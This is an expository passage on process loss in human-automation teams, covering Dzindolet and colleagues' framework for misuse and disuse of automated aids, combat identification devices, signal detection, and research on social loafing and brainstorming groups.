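# Process loss in human-machine teams: cognitive, social and motivational explanations of automation misuse and disuse

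## Automated aids and the two ways of relying on them wrongly

A person working with an automated aid often achieves less than the two could at their best. An automated aid, such as a spell-checker or a cockpit warning light, gives a person a judgement, a warning or a completed first check on a task for which the person is also responsible. Researchers call it misuse when people follow an aid although their own judgement would serve them better, and disuse when people ignore an aid although following it would serve them better. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army, Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck, Linda Pierce and Lloyd Dawe proposed that both errors share their causes with process loss, the tendency of human groups to produce less than their members could. They were working on the problem of how to stop soldiers from shooting at their own side.

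### The combat identification device

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the trade publication Army Technology. The Army responded with a programme of devices that would let a gunner check a target before firing. Its near-term choice was the Battlefield Combat Identification System, which Larsen's *Fratricide* (1994) described as the Army's first use of an identification friend-or-foe device. As the gunner took aim, the system sent an encrypted radio query to the vehicle in the sight, which replied if it had the same equipment. According to Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004), the exchange took less than a second and worked at ranges up to 5,500 metres. If a reply came, the gunner saw a flashing red dot in the sight and heard the word "Friend". If none came, the response was "Unknown".

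The system could not give a response that meant "enemy". *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, pointed out that question-and-answer equipment identifies only friends whose own equipment is compatible and working. An enemy tank gives no reply, but neither does a friendly tank with a broken transponder, an ally's tank without the system, or a bus full of civilians. Friends without the device would have been common, because the Army's near-term plan covered 6,400 selected vehicles and helicopters in a force of about five divisions, when it had twelve active divisions.

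The chance that an "unknown" vehicle is hostile therefore depends on how many of the vehicles nearby are friendly and how many of those carry a working device. In an invented example, a gunner faces 60 hostile vehicles and 40 friendly ones, and nine in ten of the friendly ones carry a working device. The gunner hears "unknown" for the 64 vehicles that return no reply, and 60 of those (94%) are hostile. The same gunner is then near a friendly column, with 10 hostile vehicles and 90 friendly ones, and only half of the friendly ones carry a working device. The gunner now hears "unknown" for 55 vehicles, and 10 of those (18%) are hostile.

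A gunner should rely almost completely on a "friend" response, since an enemy would have to fake an encrypted reply to produce it. The gunner should give "unknown" some weight on the first field and very little on the second, and should disregard it on either field after recognising the outline of a friendly turret. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that with a similar Marine Corps system, a tank commander who receives an "unknown" is meant to then apply the ordinary rules of engagement to establish whether the target is an adversary.

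*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* reports an experiment in which twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification device. The device was right either all the time or 60% of the time, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through more or less light. The device's reliability and the clarity of the goggles both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how many threats they missed. Twelve people is a small sample, but the pattern fits the device's design, since it is meant to protect friends and gives no information about enemies.

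### Reliance, trust, misuse and disuse

The terms misuse and disuse come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). It defines use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. The paper also uses the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard to how this affects the performance of the people who remain in it.

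Dzindolet and colleagues judged misuse and disuse against a standard of rational choice. A rational person relies on the aid when doing so raises gains or cuts losses, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. By this standard, neither heavy reliance nor a single bad outcome proves misuse. Suppose a device is right 95 times in 100 and a gunner's unaided eye is right 80 times. If the gunner cannot tell the device's bad calls from its good ones, it is rational for him to follow it every time, even though it will be wrong five times in 100.

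Reliance is also different from trust. Reliance is a behavior, such as holding fire because the device responded "friend", while trust is the gunner's attitude, an expectation that the device will help him when the outcome is uncertain. The two usually go together, but not always. In a dust storm, a gunner may rely on a device he distrusts because he cannot see the target. Another may trust his device but still look for himself because he will have to answer for the shot. An experimenter can observe reliance directly but usually has to ask about trust with a questionnaire, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

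Misuse and disuse can each have more than one cause. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguished appraisal errors, in which people misjudge which option is better, from action errors, in which they know which option is better and choose the other. A gunner who thinks "unknown" means "enemy" has made an appraisal error. One who accepts that the device works better than his eyesight and still refuses to use it has made an action error. Better information about the device might correct the first error but would not correct the second, because that gunner already has the information.

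### Omission and commission

When an aid fails and the person fails along with it, the person makes either an omission error or a commission error. In an omission error, the person misses something because the aid missed it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before the grounding.

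In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the aid pointed to it. Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with an example, the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. While descending through the mountains, the pilots typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer, which returned a list of matching beacons. The crew picked the first, as they were used to doing, but it was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards hit a mountainside. The crash counts as a commission error because the crew treated the top entry as advice, although the computer had only matched some letters.

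Both kinds of error are misuse, because in both the person relies on an aid that is wrong. Disuse causes harm when the person rejects an aid that is right. The paper-mill operators Lee and See mention gave up any benefit their automated controllers could have provided when they rejected them. Dzindolet and colleagues cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers admitted to turning off their automated systems.

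### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Researchers score people and aids on the same scale with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements about faint or uncertain signals. Suppose the task is to decide whether a photograph contains a hidden soldier. If it does, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If it doesn't, "yes" is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of soldier photographs that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty photographs that get one.

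Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can score 100% hits by answering "yes" every time. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the observer is guessing. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0. An observer who says "yes" more readily, with 93% hits and 31% false alarms, has a d′ of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0. The two can tell soldiers from bushes equally well, but they differ in their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they answer "yes".

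The criterion matters for disuse. Suppose an alarm with the first observer's rates monitors for a fault that is present in one check out of 100. In 10,000 checks, it sounds for 84 of the 100 real faults and for 1,584 of the 9,900 checks without a fault. Only about one alarm in twenty is genuine, so people who learn to ignore the alarm are right about nineteen times out of twenty. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced them to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the fault is.

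### The puzzle

A person who knows whether an automated aid is better or worse than they are can copy it or ignore it accordingly, so the two together should never do worse than the better of them. Since people and machines tend to make different mistakes, the pair should often do better than either alone. Dzindolet and colleagues cite several experiments in which this happened, but they also report one, by Moes and others in 1999, in which students learned after 200 trials that their aid had made half as many errors as they had. Given the choice, 67% of them still chose to ignore its decisions.

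Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, measured both failures at once with the hidden-soldier task. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The researchers measured misuse as the probability of error on slides where the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability of error on slides where it was right. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13, and misuse was more prevalent at every level of reliability.

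This measure does not quite match the definition. It counts every error on a slide where the aid was wrong as misuse, even when the student would have missed the soldier anyway. And a student who sensibly copied a superior aid on every slide would get the worst possible misuse score.

The two figures also allow a rough calculation whose result is not obvious from comparing the rates. It assumes the figures are plain error rates that hold at every level of reliability, and it uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 slides.

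| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person's errors where the aid is wrong | 27 | 108 |
| Person's errors where the aid is right | 117 | 78 |
| Person's errors in all | 144 | 186 |
| Errors by the aid alone | 100 | 400 |

With the poor aid, the person makes far fewer errors than the machine would have made alone. With the good aid, the person makes 44 more errors than the machine would have made alone, mostly on slides where the machine was right. Misuse has the higher rate, but a good aid is wrong so rarely that disuse can still cause more errors. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures pool all three aids and the researchers derived them from a curve of hits against false alarms rather than by counting wrong answers.

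The pair can also perform worse than the person alone. Someone who would catch 95 faults in 100 by hand, but stops looking because an alarm catches 90, ends up catching 90. In experiments, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they did the monitoring themselves. Improving the machine does not always solve the problem. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 signal detection analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who found that the criterion at which an aid performs best alone is not the one at which the aid and its human monitor perform best together.

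Dzindolet and Dawe worked at Cameron University, Beck at Appalachian State University, and Pierce at the Army Research Laboratory, which issued the framework report in March 2001. The slide experiment appeared in *Military Psychology* the same year. An article on how people judge human and automated aids appeared in *Human Factors* in 2002, as did the book chapter on appraisal and action errors. In 2003, Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and two new co-authors published further experiments on trust and reliance.

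## Process loss in human groups

Writers often call process loss a sociological idea, but it comes from the social psychology of small groups. Ivan Steiner, an American social psychologist, modelled group productivity in a 1966 article and gave his full account in the book *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). His formula is short:

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses due to faulty process

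Potential productivity is what a group would achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities. It depends on the demands of the task and the resources of the members. "Process" is everything the members do to turn those resources into a result, such as how they divide the work, whose answer they accept and how hard each person works.

Steiner's formula is true by definition, because he defined process loss as the difference between a group's potential and actual productivity. It is informative only when a researcher can calculate the potential independently of the group's result and then find out what caused the difference. The potential of a rope-pulling team is the sum of what its members pull alone, but nobody knows how to calculate the potential of a committee drafting a policy.

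### Potential productivity and the type of task

Steiner sorted tasks by whether members can divide the work and by what counts as success. *Task performance*, a university course outline on his typology, illustrates this with a river trip. The party can divide the packing of the rafts, but lifting the boat is a unitary task because everyone has to do it together. Getting down the river in record time is a maximising task, where more or faster is better. Choosing the ideal path through the rapids is an optimising task, where success means coming close to a correct answer.

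How members' contributions combine determines a group's potential. In an additive task, the contributions are summed, so three people who can clear 10, 6 and 2 barrows of snow an hour have a potential of 18 barrows an hour.

In a disjunctive task, the group must choose one member's answer, so its potential is that of its best member. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If such groups solve the puzzle 60% of the time, they do twice as well as a single person but still show a large process loss. In many of the groups that failed, somebody presumably had the answer but did not persuade the others.

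In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. Climbers on one rope, for example, can move only as fast as the slowest. The weakest member therefore limits the group's potential. If each of five people has a 90% chance of doing their part without a mistake, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Adding people lowers the potential, so a large climbing party that moves slowly may have no process loss.

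In a discretionary task, the members decide how to combine their contributions. For example, if three people guess the weight of a 600-kilogram ox at 560, 620 and 650 kilograms, they could let one person decide or take the average, 610, which is closer than any individual guess. A different weighting of the guesses would give exactly 600. The group's potential is therefore very high, but the group cannot know the best weighting before it learns the answer.

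### Ringelmann's rope

The classic case of process loss involves an additive task. Maximilien Ringelmann asked men to pull on a rope alone and in groups, and measured the force. He was a French agricultural engineer who published in 1913, according to Schimmel and Daniel's open-textbook chapter *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*. He had started with horses and oxen because he wanted to make farm labour more efficient. Later psychologists knew of the work mostly through a short German summary from 1927, and some mistook Ringelmann for a German psychologist who had never managed to publish.

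One man pulled 63 kilograms on average, three men together pulled 160, and eight pulled 248. Pairs pulled 93% of the sum of their solo pulls, groups of three 85%, and groups of eight only 49%. If the percentage fell evenly between three men and eight, seven men would have pulled about as much as eight (3.93 and 3.92 times one man's pull), so the eighth man would have added nothing.

Steiner blamed coordination loss. Men on a rope pull at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions, and any two of them can be out of step, so the loss should grow with the number of pairs. The figures fit this account closely. Measured in units of one man's solo pull, two men lost 0.14, three lost 0.45 and eight lost 4.08. Two men form one pair, three form three and eight form 28, so each group lost about 0.15 per pair. But this does not show that coordination was the cause, since men who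 tried less hard in bigger groups could have produced the same numbers.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, set out to separate coordination loss from motivation loss, which arises when people put in less effort than they would alone. They first repeated Ringelmann's experiment with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. A wooden frame held the rope a metre off the ground and gave each man a footrest, so that nobody slipped or pulled at a bad angle. Pairs reached 91% of their potential, threes 82% and sixes 78%. The decline from one man to three resembled Ringelmann's, but it almost stopped after that. The researchers suspected that their apparatus had removed some of the mechanical losses in Ringelmann's data.

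The experimenters then tested 36 men one at a time, each in a sham rope-pulling group with five confederates. Everyone wore a blindfold, on the pretext that the study was about visual feedback, and the real participant always stood in front. When he was supposed to be pulling with others, the confederate behind him made the rope sway by an inch or two and someone made sounds of exertion, but no confederate pulled. No participant became suspicious. Since only one man was pulling, poor coordination could not reduce the measured force. The men still pulled at about 90% of their solo force when they believed they had one partner, 85% with two and 86% with five.

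In groups of six, the real groups lost 22 points and the sham groups lost 14, which leaves 8 points for coordination loss. By this estimate, reduced effort accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total loss. For pairs, the sham loss (10 points) is slightly larger than the real loss (9), which would make the coordination loss negative. The two studies tested different men with somewhat different procedures, and Ingham and colleagues warned against comparing them strictly, but they did establish that effort falls when a person believes others are pulling too.

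Another possible explanation is that being watched made the men pull harder when alone, and that pulling with others did not affect their effort. A man pulling alone knew that five idle people were watching him, but he had no such audience when he thought all six were pulling.

### Shouting in real and sham groups

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) kept audience size constant. They replaced rope pulling with clapping and shouting, which need less equipment, and coined the term "social loafing" for reduced effort in groups.

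In the first experiment by Latané and colleagues, eight groups of six male students at Ohio State University clapped and cheered as loudly as they could, alone and in groups of two, four and six. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their solo sound pressure, fours 51% and sixes 40%. Acoustics alone would predict about 71%, 50% and 41% if every student had made as much noise as possible, because the pressure of independent sounds grows only with the square root of the number of sources. The results therefore do not in themselves show any loafing. Latané and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they knew that sound waves interfere with each other and that voices vary in direction and timing, and they ran a further experiment to address these effects.

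In that experiment, six new groups of six men wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting at 90 decibels, so they could hear neither themselves nor anyone else. On some trials, two or six of them actually shouted together. On others, one man heard on a separate soundtrack that he was shouting with one partner or with all the rest, while the others heard that he was shouting alone. This allowed the researchers to run sham groups without confederates. In the table, output per person is set at 100 for solo shouting, and the split is calculated by subtraction.

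| | Pairs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Output in real groups | 66 | 36 |
| Output in sham groups | 82 | 74 |
| Total loss (100 − real) | 34 | 64 |
| Loss from loafing (100 − sham) | 18 | 26 |
| Loss from coordination (sham − real) | 16 | 38 |
| Loafing as a share of the total loss | 53% | 41% |

The share of the loss due to loafing fell from a little over half in pairs to about two-fifths in groups of six, because coordination loss more than doubled while loafing grew by less than half. Latané and colleagues' conclusion that half of the loss came from loafing and half from poor coordination is therefore only roughly right.

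Subtraction also attributes more of the loss to loafing, because it removes lost effort first and assigns only the remainder to coordination. Men in groups of six gave 74% of their effort and the group delivered 36% of its potential. If the two losses multiply instead, the men's voices combined at 36/74, or 49% efficiency. At full effort, the same inefficiency would have reduced output by 51 points, and loafing would then have removed only another 13, about a fifth of the total loss. The experiment provides firm evidence that people shouted less hard when they thought others were shouting with them, but much weaker evidence about how much of the total loss this explains. The sample was also small, since the researchers treated the group as the unit of analysis and there were six groups.

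The researchers offered several reasons why people might loaf. People may expect others to slack and cut their own effort to keep things fair. They may aim to make enough noise instead of as much as possible, although the researchers doubted this because they had drilled the students to chorus "As loud as we can!" beforehand. Working in a group may also weaken the link between effort and reward. If the experimenter's approval depends on the total and the members share it equally, each member of a group of six gets only a sixth of whatever his extra effort earns, though the effort is just as tiring. His incentive to try is proportional to 1/n in a group of n people. The students also shouted both alone and in groups, so it would have made sense for them to save their voices for the trials in which the researchers could measure them individually.

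All of this fits Latané's earlier theory of social impact, in which pressure from outside a group divides among its members, much as responsibility diffuses among witnesses to an emergency. If weakened rewards explain loafing, it should shrink when observers can identify each member's contribution. Schimmel and Daniel cite a 1981 study by Williams and others in which it did.

### When people loaf and when they do not

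In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people put in less effort when working collectively than when working individually, a moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a normal curve with the same spread in both conditions, the typical group member works about as hard as someone at the 33rd percentile of those working alone.

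Loafing varied a lot around this average. It was greater when a person's contribution duplicated those of others and when people expected their co-workers to do well. It shrank or disappeared when observers could evaluate each person's output, when the task mattered to the participants, and when they worked with friends or in a group they valued. Women loafed less than men, and people in Eastern cultures less than people in Western ones. Karau and Williams explained the pattern with a version of expectancy-value theory, in which people work hard to the extent that they expect their effort to bring about something they want.

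Comparing cultures matters because the early experiments drew on a narrow group. Ingham and colleagues and Latané and colleagues tested male students at American universities, mostly in groups that lasted only one session. Schimmel and Daniel describe a 1989 study by Earley in which people from collectivist cultures were less prone to loafing, and they conclude that loafing depends on circumstances and is not a fixed human trait. Their chapter comes from FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, but it reports no new replication of the rope or shouting experiments. The 1993 meta-analysis predates most of the methods that reviewers now use to detect missing null results, so the true average effect may be lower than 0.44. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its exact size, because many studies with different tasks support it.

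Distinguishing social loafing from free riding is useful, although researchers often use the terms as synonyms, as Dzindolet and colleagues do in their framework. Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, whatever the reason. Free riding is one reason for it. The free rider calculates, perhaps without much thought, that the group will succeed anyway and that he will share the benefit. The term comes from economics, where it describes people who enjoy a public good without paying for it. Embarrassment can also cause social loafing, as when a person shouts less in company, but this is not free riding.

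Group members are tempted to free ride when they feel dispensable, that is, when they believe the group would succeed without their effort. Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun showed in 1983 that this depends on Steiner's task types. On a disjunctive task, where only the best performance counted, the less able members made less effort because their result was unlikely to matter. On a conjunctive task, where the worst performance counted, the more able members made less effort because a weaker partner would set the score whatever they did. The same person may therefore work hard or hold back on the same activity, depending on how the group combines its results and how good the partner is.

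A weak partner can also make people work harder in a group than they would individually. This effect, called social compensation, occurs when people expect a co-worker to do badly and care about the result. Williams and Karau found it in 1991 in three experiments in which people generated ideas for a common pool. In one, a confederate said how hard he meant to work, and in another, how good he was at the task. Participants compensated when they had reason to expect little from him, but not when the task seemed unimportant. A strong partner, by contrast, can encourage people to coast.

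Compensation is a process gain, an improvement over what members would have achieved separately, and Steiner's formula has no term for it. In *Why Teams Don't Work*, Hackman recalls being surprised by the omission when, as a new doctoral student, he saw Steiner write the equation on the board in a course on group dynamics. There was already evidence of process gains from the 1920s, when the German psychologist Otto Köhler had members of a Berlin rowing club lift a weighted bar until they were exhausted, either alone or in small groups with a proportionally heavier bar. The group task was conjunctive because the lifting ended when the weakest man gave up. Weaker men often lasted longer with a moderately stronger partner than they did alone.

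Researchers can keep the formula by adding a term for gains or by counting a gain as a negative loss. Neither change corrects the way they usually estimate potential, which is from what people do alone. People working alone do not always do their best, so someone who shouts at 80% of capacity alone and 90% with others appears to exceed their potential only because the researcher measured it too low.

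### Brainstorming and the three classes of explanation

The automation framework took its classes of explanation from a different line of research, on brainstorming, in which a group tries to produce as many ideas as possible while holding back criticism. To estimate a group's potential output, researchers use a nominal group. They ask the same number of people to work separately, then pool their ideas and count duplicates once. Nominal groups usually produce more ideas than real ones.

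Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why people produce fewer ideas in groups than on their own. They considered free riding, evaluation apprehension (people keep quiet because they worry what others will think) and production blocking (only one person can speak at a time). People produced more ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them individually rather than as a group, so free riding seems to have played some part. But the gap between people in groups and people on their own remained large even with individual assessment. Making people nervous about being judged reduced their output, but did not explain why real groups did worse.

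Production blocking explained more of the loss than any other cause. In the last experiment, some people worked in separate rooms but could speak only when nobody else was talking. They produced far fewer ideas than people who could speak whenever they liked. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, also names production blocking as the major cause. On this evidence, the loss in brainstorming groups is mainly a coordination loss, and loafing accounts for a small part of it.

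In 1991 Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas reached a different conclusion from a meta-analysis. They sorted the explanations into procedural ones, such as blocking; social psychological ones, about the effects of other people's presence; and economic ones, such as free riding. They then tested which class best predicted when real groups fell furthest behind nominal groups. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down, and when members of the nominal group worked alone rather than side by side.

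Mullen and his co-authors judged this pattern highly consistent with the social psychological explanations, only marginally consistent with the procedural ones and highly inconsistent with the economic ones. For example, the loss grew when an experimenter was in the room, as it should if being observed makes people nervous and they perform worse. If people were tempted to free ride, observation should have made the loss smaller.

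Diehl and Stroebe, whose experiments pointed to blocking, replied that meta-analysis had little to offer in a field with so few studies and such consistent results, and that experiments that introduced or removed a cause were a better guide. Their argument is stronger on blocking, because their last experiment applied the turn-taking rule to people who were not working as a group, and most of the loss still appeared. The meta-analysis could only compare studies that also differed in other ways.

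Dzindolet and colleagues cite Mullen, Johnson and Salas for the claim that cognitive, social and motivational processes cause productivity loss in groups. The labels in that meta-analysis are "economic", "social psychological" and "procedural", which match those three only in part. "Economic" corresponds fairly well to "motivational", since both cover people who save effort because others share the task. "Social psychological" refers in the brainstorming research to the effects of an audience, whereas the social part of the automation framework is mainly about trust. "Procedural" has no obvious counterpart. Waiting one's turn may reduce productivity by disrupting thought, and later brainstorming researchers built a cognitive model of how this happens, but that is quite different from the cognitive process in the automation framework, which is accepting somebody else's answer to avoid thinking.

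The mismatch matters most for the motivational explanation, because the economic class fitted the evidence worst in the meta-analysis that the framework cites. The claim that people put in less effort when they work with a capable partner has much better support in the sham-group studies of the 1970s, the 78 studies that Karau and Williams combined, and Kerr and Bruun's work on dispensability.

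## Applying process loss to a person and an automated aid

Dzindolet and colleagues extended process loss from groups of people to a person with a machine in a single paragraph of their 2001 report. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Cognitive, social and motivational processes make groups produce less than they could.
2. A person working with an automated aid is a group with one non-human member.
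3. Three hypotheses about over-reliance on automation, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had published in 1996, match those three processes.
4. The same processes therefore cause misuse and disuse of automated aids.

Mosier and Skitka's "cognitive miser" hypothesis is that people accept the aid's answer to save mental effort. The "authority" hypothesis is that they treat the computer as the expert. The third hypothesis, diffusion of responsibility, is that they feel less responsible for the result because the machine shares the task.

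Dzindolet and colleagues write "productivity loss" and do not cite Steiner. Their report never defines the potential output of a person with an aid, so nobody can use it to calculate a loss in Steiner's sense. Their headings can also mislead, because they put trust in the aid under "social" and diffusion of responsibility under "motivational", although diffusion of responsibility began as an idea about the presence of other people. An experiment on trust therefore tests their social explanation but does not show whether people feel less responsible when they work with a machine.

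The premises also do not fully support the conclusion. Mosier and Skitka were explaining over-reliance, so their hypotheses give no direct reason for disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge this for the first hypothesis, since someone who copies the aid to avoid thinking will not ignore it. They use the social explanation to account for disuse instead, because people who distrust a good aid reject it. A person who overrules a correct aid makes much the same mistake as a group that rejects its best member's answer, a closer parallel from group research that they did not use.

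### The model in full

The model centres on perceived utility, which is how reliable a person believes the aid is compared with how reliable they believe they are. Both beliefs reflect actual performance, but with errors. People initially expect machines to be nearly perfect (the bias toward automation), which inflates their estimate of the aid's reliability, while self-serving biases inflate their estimate of their own. Task difficulty also affects the comparison.

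High perceived utility increases reliance in two ways, one social and one motivational. The social effect is that people trust the aid more than themselves and so follow it. The motivational effect is that they see their own effort as dispensable, so they try less hard and leave the decision to the aid. Two other social influences, a wish to feel in control and a feeling that one ought to rely on one's own work, affect reliance independently of perceived utility.

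Dzindolet and colleagues took their account of what causes effort from the social psychologist James Shepperd's version of expectancy-value theory. In this theory, people work hard if they think their effort affects the group's success, if that success affects what they get, and if what they get is worth the effort. Rewards and penalties make the outcome more important. Fatigue, boredom, other tasks and the trouble of switching between manual and automatic control make the effort more of a burden.

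The cognitive explanation starts with the timing of the aid's answer. If the answer arrives before the person decides, it can replace the person's own search for information.

Because perceived utility leads to both trust and reduced effort, the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a baggage screener believes that her scanner's software misses one weapon in 50 and she misses one in 10. She lets through a bag that the software has cleared, and it contains a knife. She may have looked at the image, felt unsure and deferred to the software, or she may have barely looked because she thought it unnecessary. Both follow from the same belief, so a study that finds more reliance among people with a high opinion of their aid supports both explanations equally. Dzindolet and colleagues advised researchers to hold two of the processes constant while testing the third. In two of their own experiments,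 for example, choosing the aid's decisions took as much effort as choosing one's own, which removed laziness as a reason for the choice.

The model specifies the direction of each process's effect but not its strength. The bias toward automation pushes people toward misuse and self-serving biases push them toward disuse, so the model can fit either result after the fact. Dzindolet and colleagues list the relative strength of the processes as a question for future research.

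The link from effort to reliance is also doubtful. In the model, people who try harder do the job themselves and rely on the aid less. But they could instead put their effort into checking the aid, which would make their reliance more accurate without making it less frequent. The predictions about high stakes are inconsistent on this point. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that large rewards and penalties lead people to do the work themselves and so risk disuse, but then predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments.

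### Whether an aid can be a group member

The second premise has some experimental support. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items, such as a compass and a bottle of salt tablets, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked the items again. The experimenters told some students that they and the "blue computer" formed the "blue team", and told others that they were individuals working with a "green computer". They also told some students to expect the same evaluation as the computer, and others to expect an evaluation based only on their own work.

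The shared evaluation affected every outcome measured, while the team label had no detectable effect on any of them. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, rated the computer's information as better and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The information was identical in every condition, and the computer's ranking had no independent merit because the program derived it from the student's own by a fixed rule. For example, if the student ranked an item second, the computer ranked it fifth.

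Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person. But their experiment had no human partner, so the comparison rests on earlier studies of human groups. They measured opinions and conformity but not effort, so their result supports the social part of the framework, in which a person accepts influence from a machine, but has little bearing on whether a person puts in less effort when working with one.

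One objection to calling an automated aid a group member is that it has no effort to withhold, no stake in the result and no opinion of its partner. *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (Groom, 2008) raises a related difficulty by setting out the conversational abilities that a teammate needs. The word "team" matters less to the 2001 argument than whether the causes of process loss depend on the qualities the machine lacks.

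Some causes of process loss in groups clearly depend on the partner being human. People may cut their effort to match partners whom they suspect of slacking, but an aid that performs badly is not being lazy. People may keep quiet in a brainstorming session because they fear what the others will think, but a warning light cannot judge them. An aid also takes no share of the reward, so a person working with one can keep everything that extra effort earns.

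Dispensability requires only that the partner be competent. Suppose an inspector catches 95 faults in 100 if she concentrates and 80 if she makes less effort. When she works alone, concentrating catches 15 more faults. If an alarm catches 90 of the 100 and its misses are unrelated to hers, her concentration matters only for the other ten, and it catches 1.5 more of them on average. She could reasonably decide that this is not worth the strain.

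This depends on how the procedure combines the two contributions. In the example, a fault is found if either the inspector or the alarm catches it. If she must instead confirm every alarm before anyone acts, faults that the alarm detects are still missed when her attention lapses, and concentrating lets the team catch 13.5 more faults. Under that rule, her effort is less dispensable with a good alarm than with a bad one. Kerr and Bruun found a similar effect of task type in human groups, but the 2001 model has no variable for it.

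Coordination loss also applies to a person and an automated aid, although in a different form. Instead of having to pull at the same moment, as a team pulling a rope does, the person has to combine the aid's judgment with their own, and can do it badly.

Diffusion of responsibility is harder to apply to a person and a machine. A machine cannot take the blame in a court or a disciplinary hearing, but a person may still feel that the decision was partly the machine's, or that the manufacturer should answer for it. Dzindolet and colleagues also concede that the contribution of a person working with a machine is usually identifiable and evaluated. Both conditions reduce loafing in human groups, and they leave both out of the model. The concession fits awkwardly with the desert experiment, where students felt less like teammates when they expected to be evaluated only on their own work.

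The second premise is therefore stronger than the argument requires. For people to misuse an aid because their own effort seems dispensable, there need only be a joint result and a belief that the aid is good. Accepting an answer to avoid thinking doesn't require a partner. Only diffusion of responsibility seems to require a second party who can share the responsibility.

### Three baselines for the pair

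Measuring process loss requires a baseline for what the pair could have achieved. The least demanding baseline is what the person achieves alone, which suits a buyer who wants to know whether an aid helps. The second is what the better partner achieves alone. A pair that falls short of this would do better by relying on that partner entirely. The most demanding is what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by combining the evidence of both partners. Only this baseline matches Steiner's potential productivity, which assumes the best use of every member's abilities. Dzindolet and colleagues use the second baseline when they describe the hope that a person with an automated aid will outperform either partner alone. They come closer to the third when they complain that such pairs do not always function optimally.

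A calculation with the hidden-soldier task shows how much the choice matters. Half of the slides contain a soldier. The person and the aid each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, neither favours "yes" over "no", and their errors are independent. The evidence averages 0.75 standard deviations above the midpoint on slides with a soldier and 0.75 below it on empty slides. Each partner is therefore correct on 77.3% of slides, the share of a standard normal distribution below 0.75.

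Suppose the aid gives only a yes or a no. Its "yes" makes a soldier 3.4 times as likely as an empty slide (0.773 ÷ 0.227). An ideal person would also answer "yes" unless her own evidence against a soldier was stronger than 3.4 to 1. In practice, she lowers her cutoff by 0.82 standard deviations (ln 3.41 ÷ 1.5) after a "yes" and raises it by the same amount after a "no". This makes her correct on 94.16% of the slides where the aid is right and on 47.27% of those where it is wrong, so her overall accuracy is:

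0.7734 × 0.9416 + 0.2266 × 0.4727 = 0.8353

An aid that reports the strength of its evidence is more useful, because the person can discount a weak "yes". If the person and the aid have independent evidence, the squares of their sensitivities add up, so the pair's highest possible d′ is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12, and its highest possible accuracy is 85.6%. The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a better aid.

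| Percentage of slides correct | Aid with d′ of 1.5 | Aid with d′ of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Aid alone | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Best combination, yes-or-no aid | 83.5 | 87.2 |
| Best combination, graded aid | 85.6 | 89.4 |

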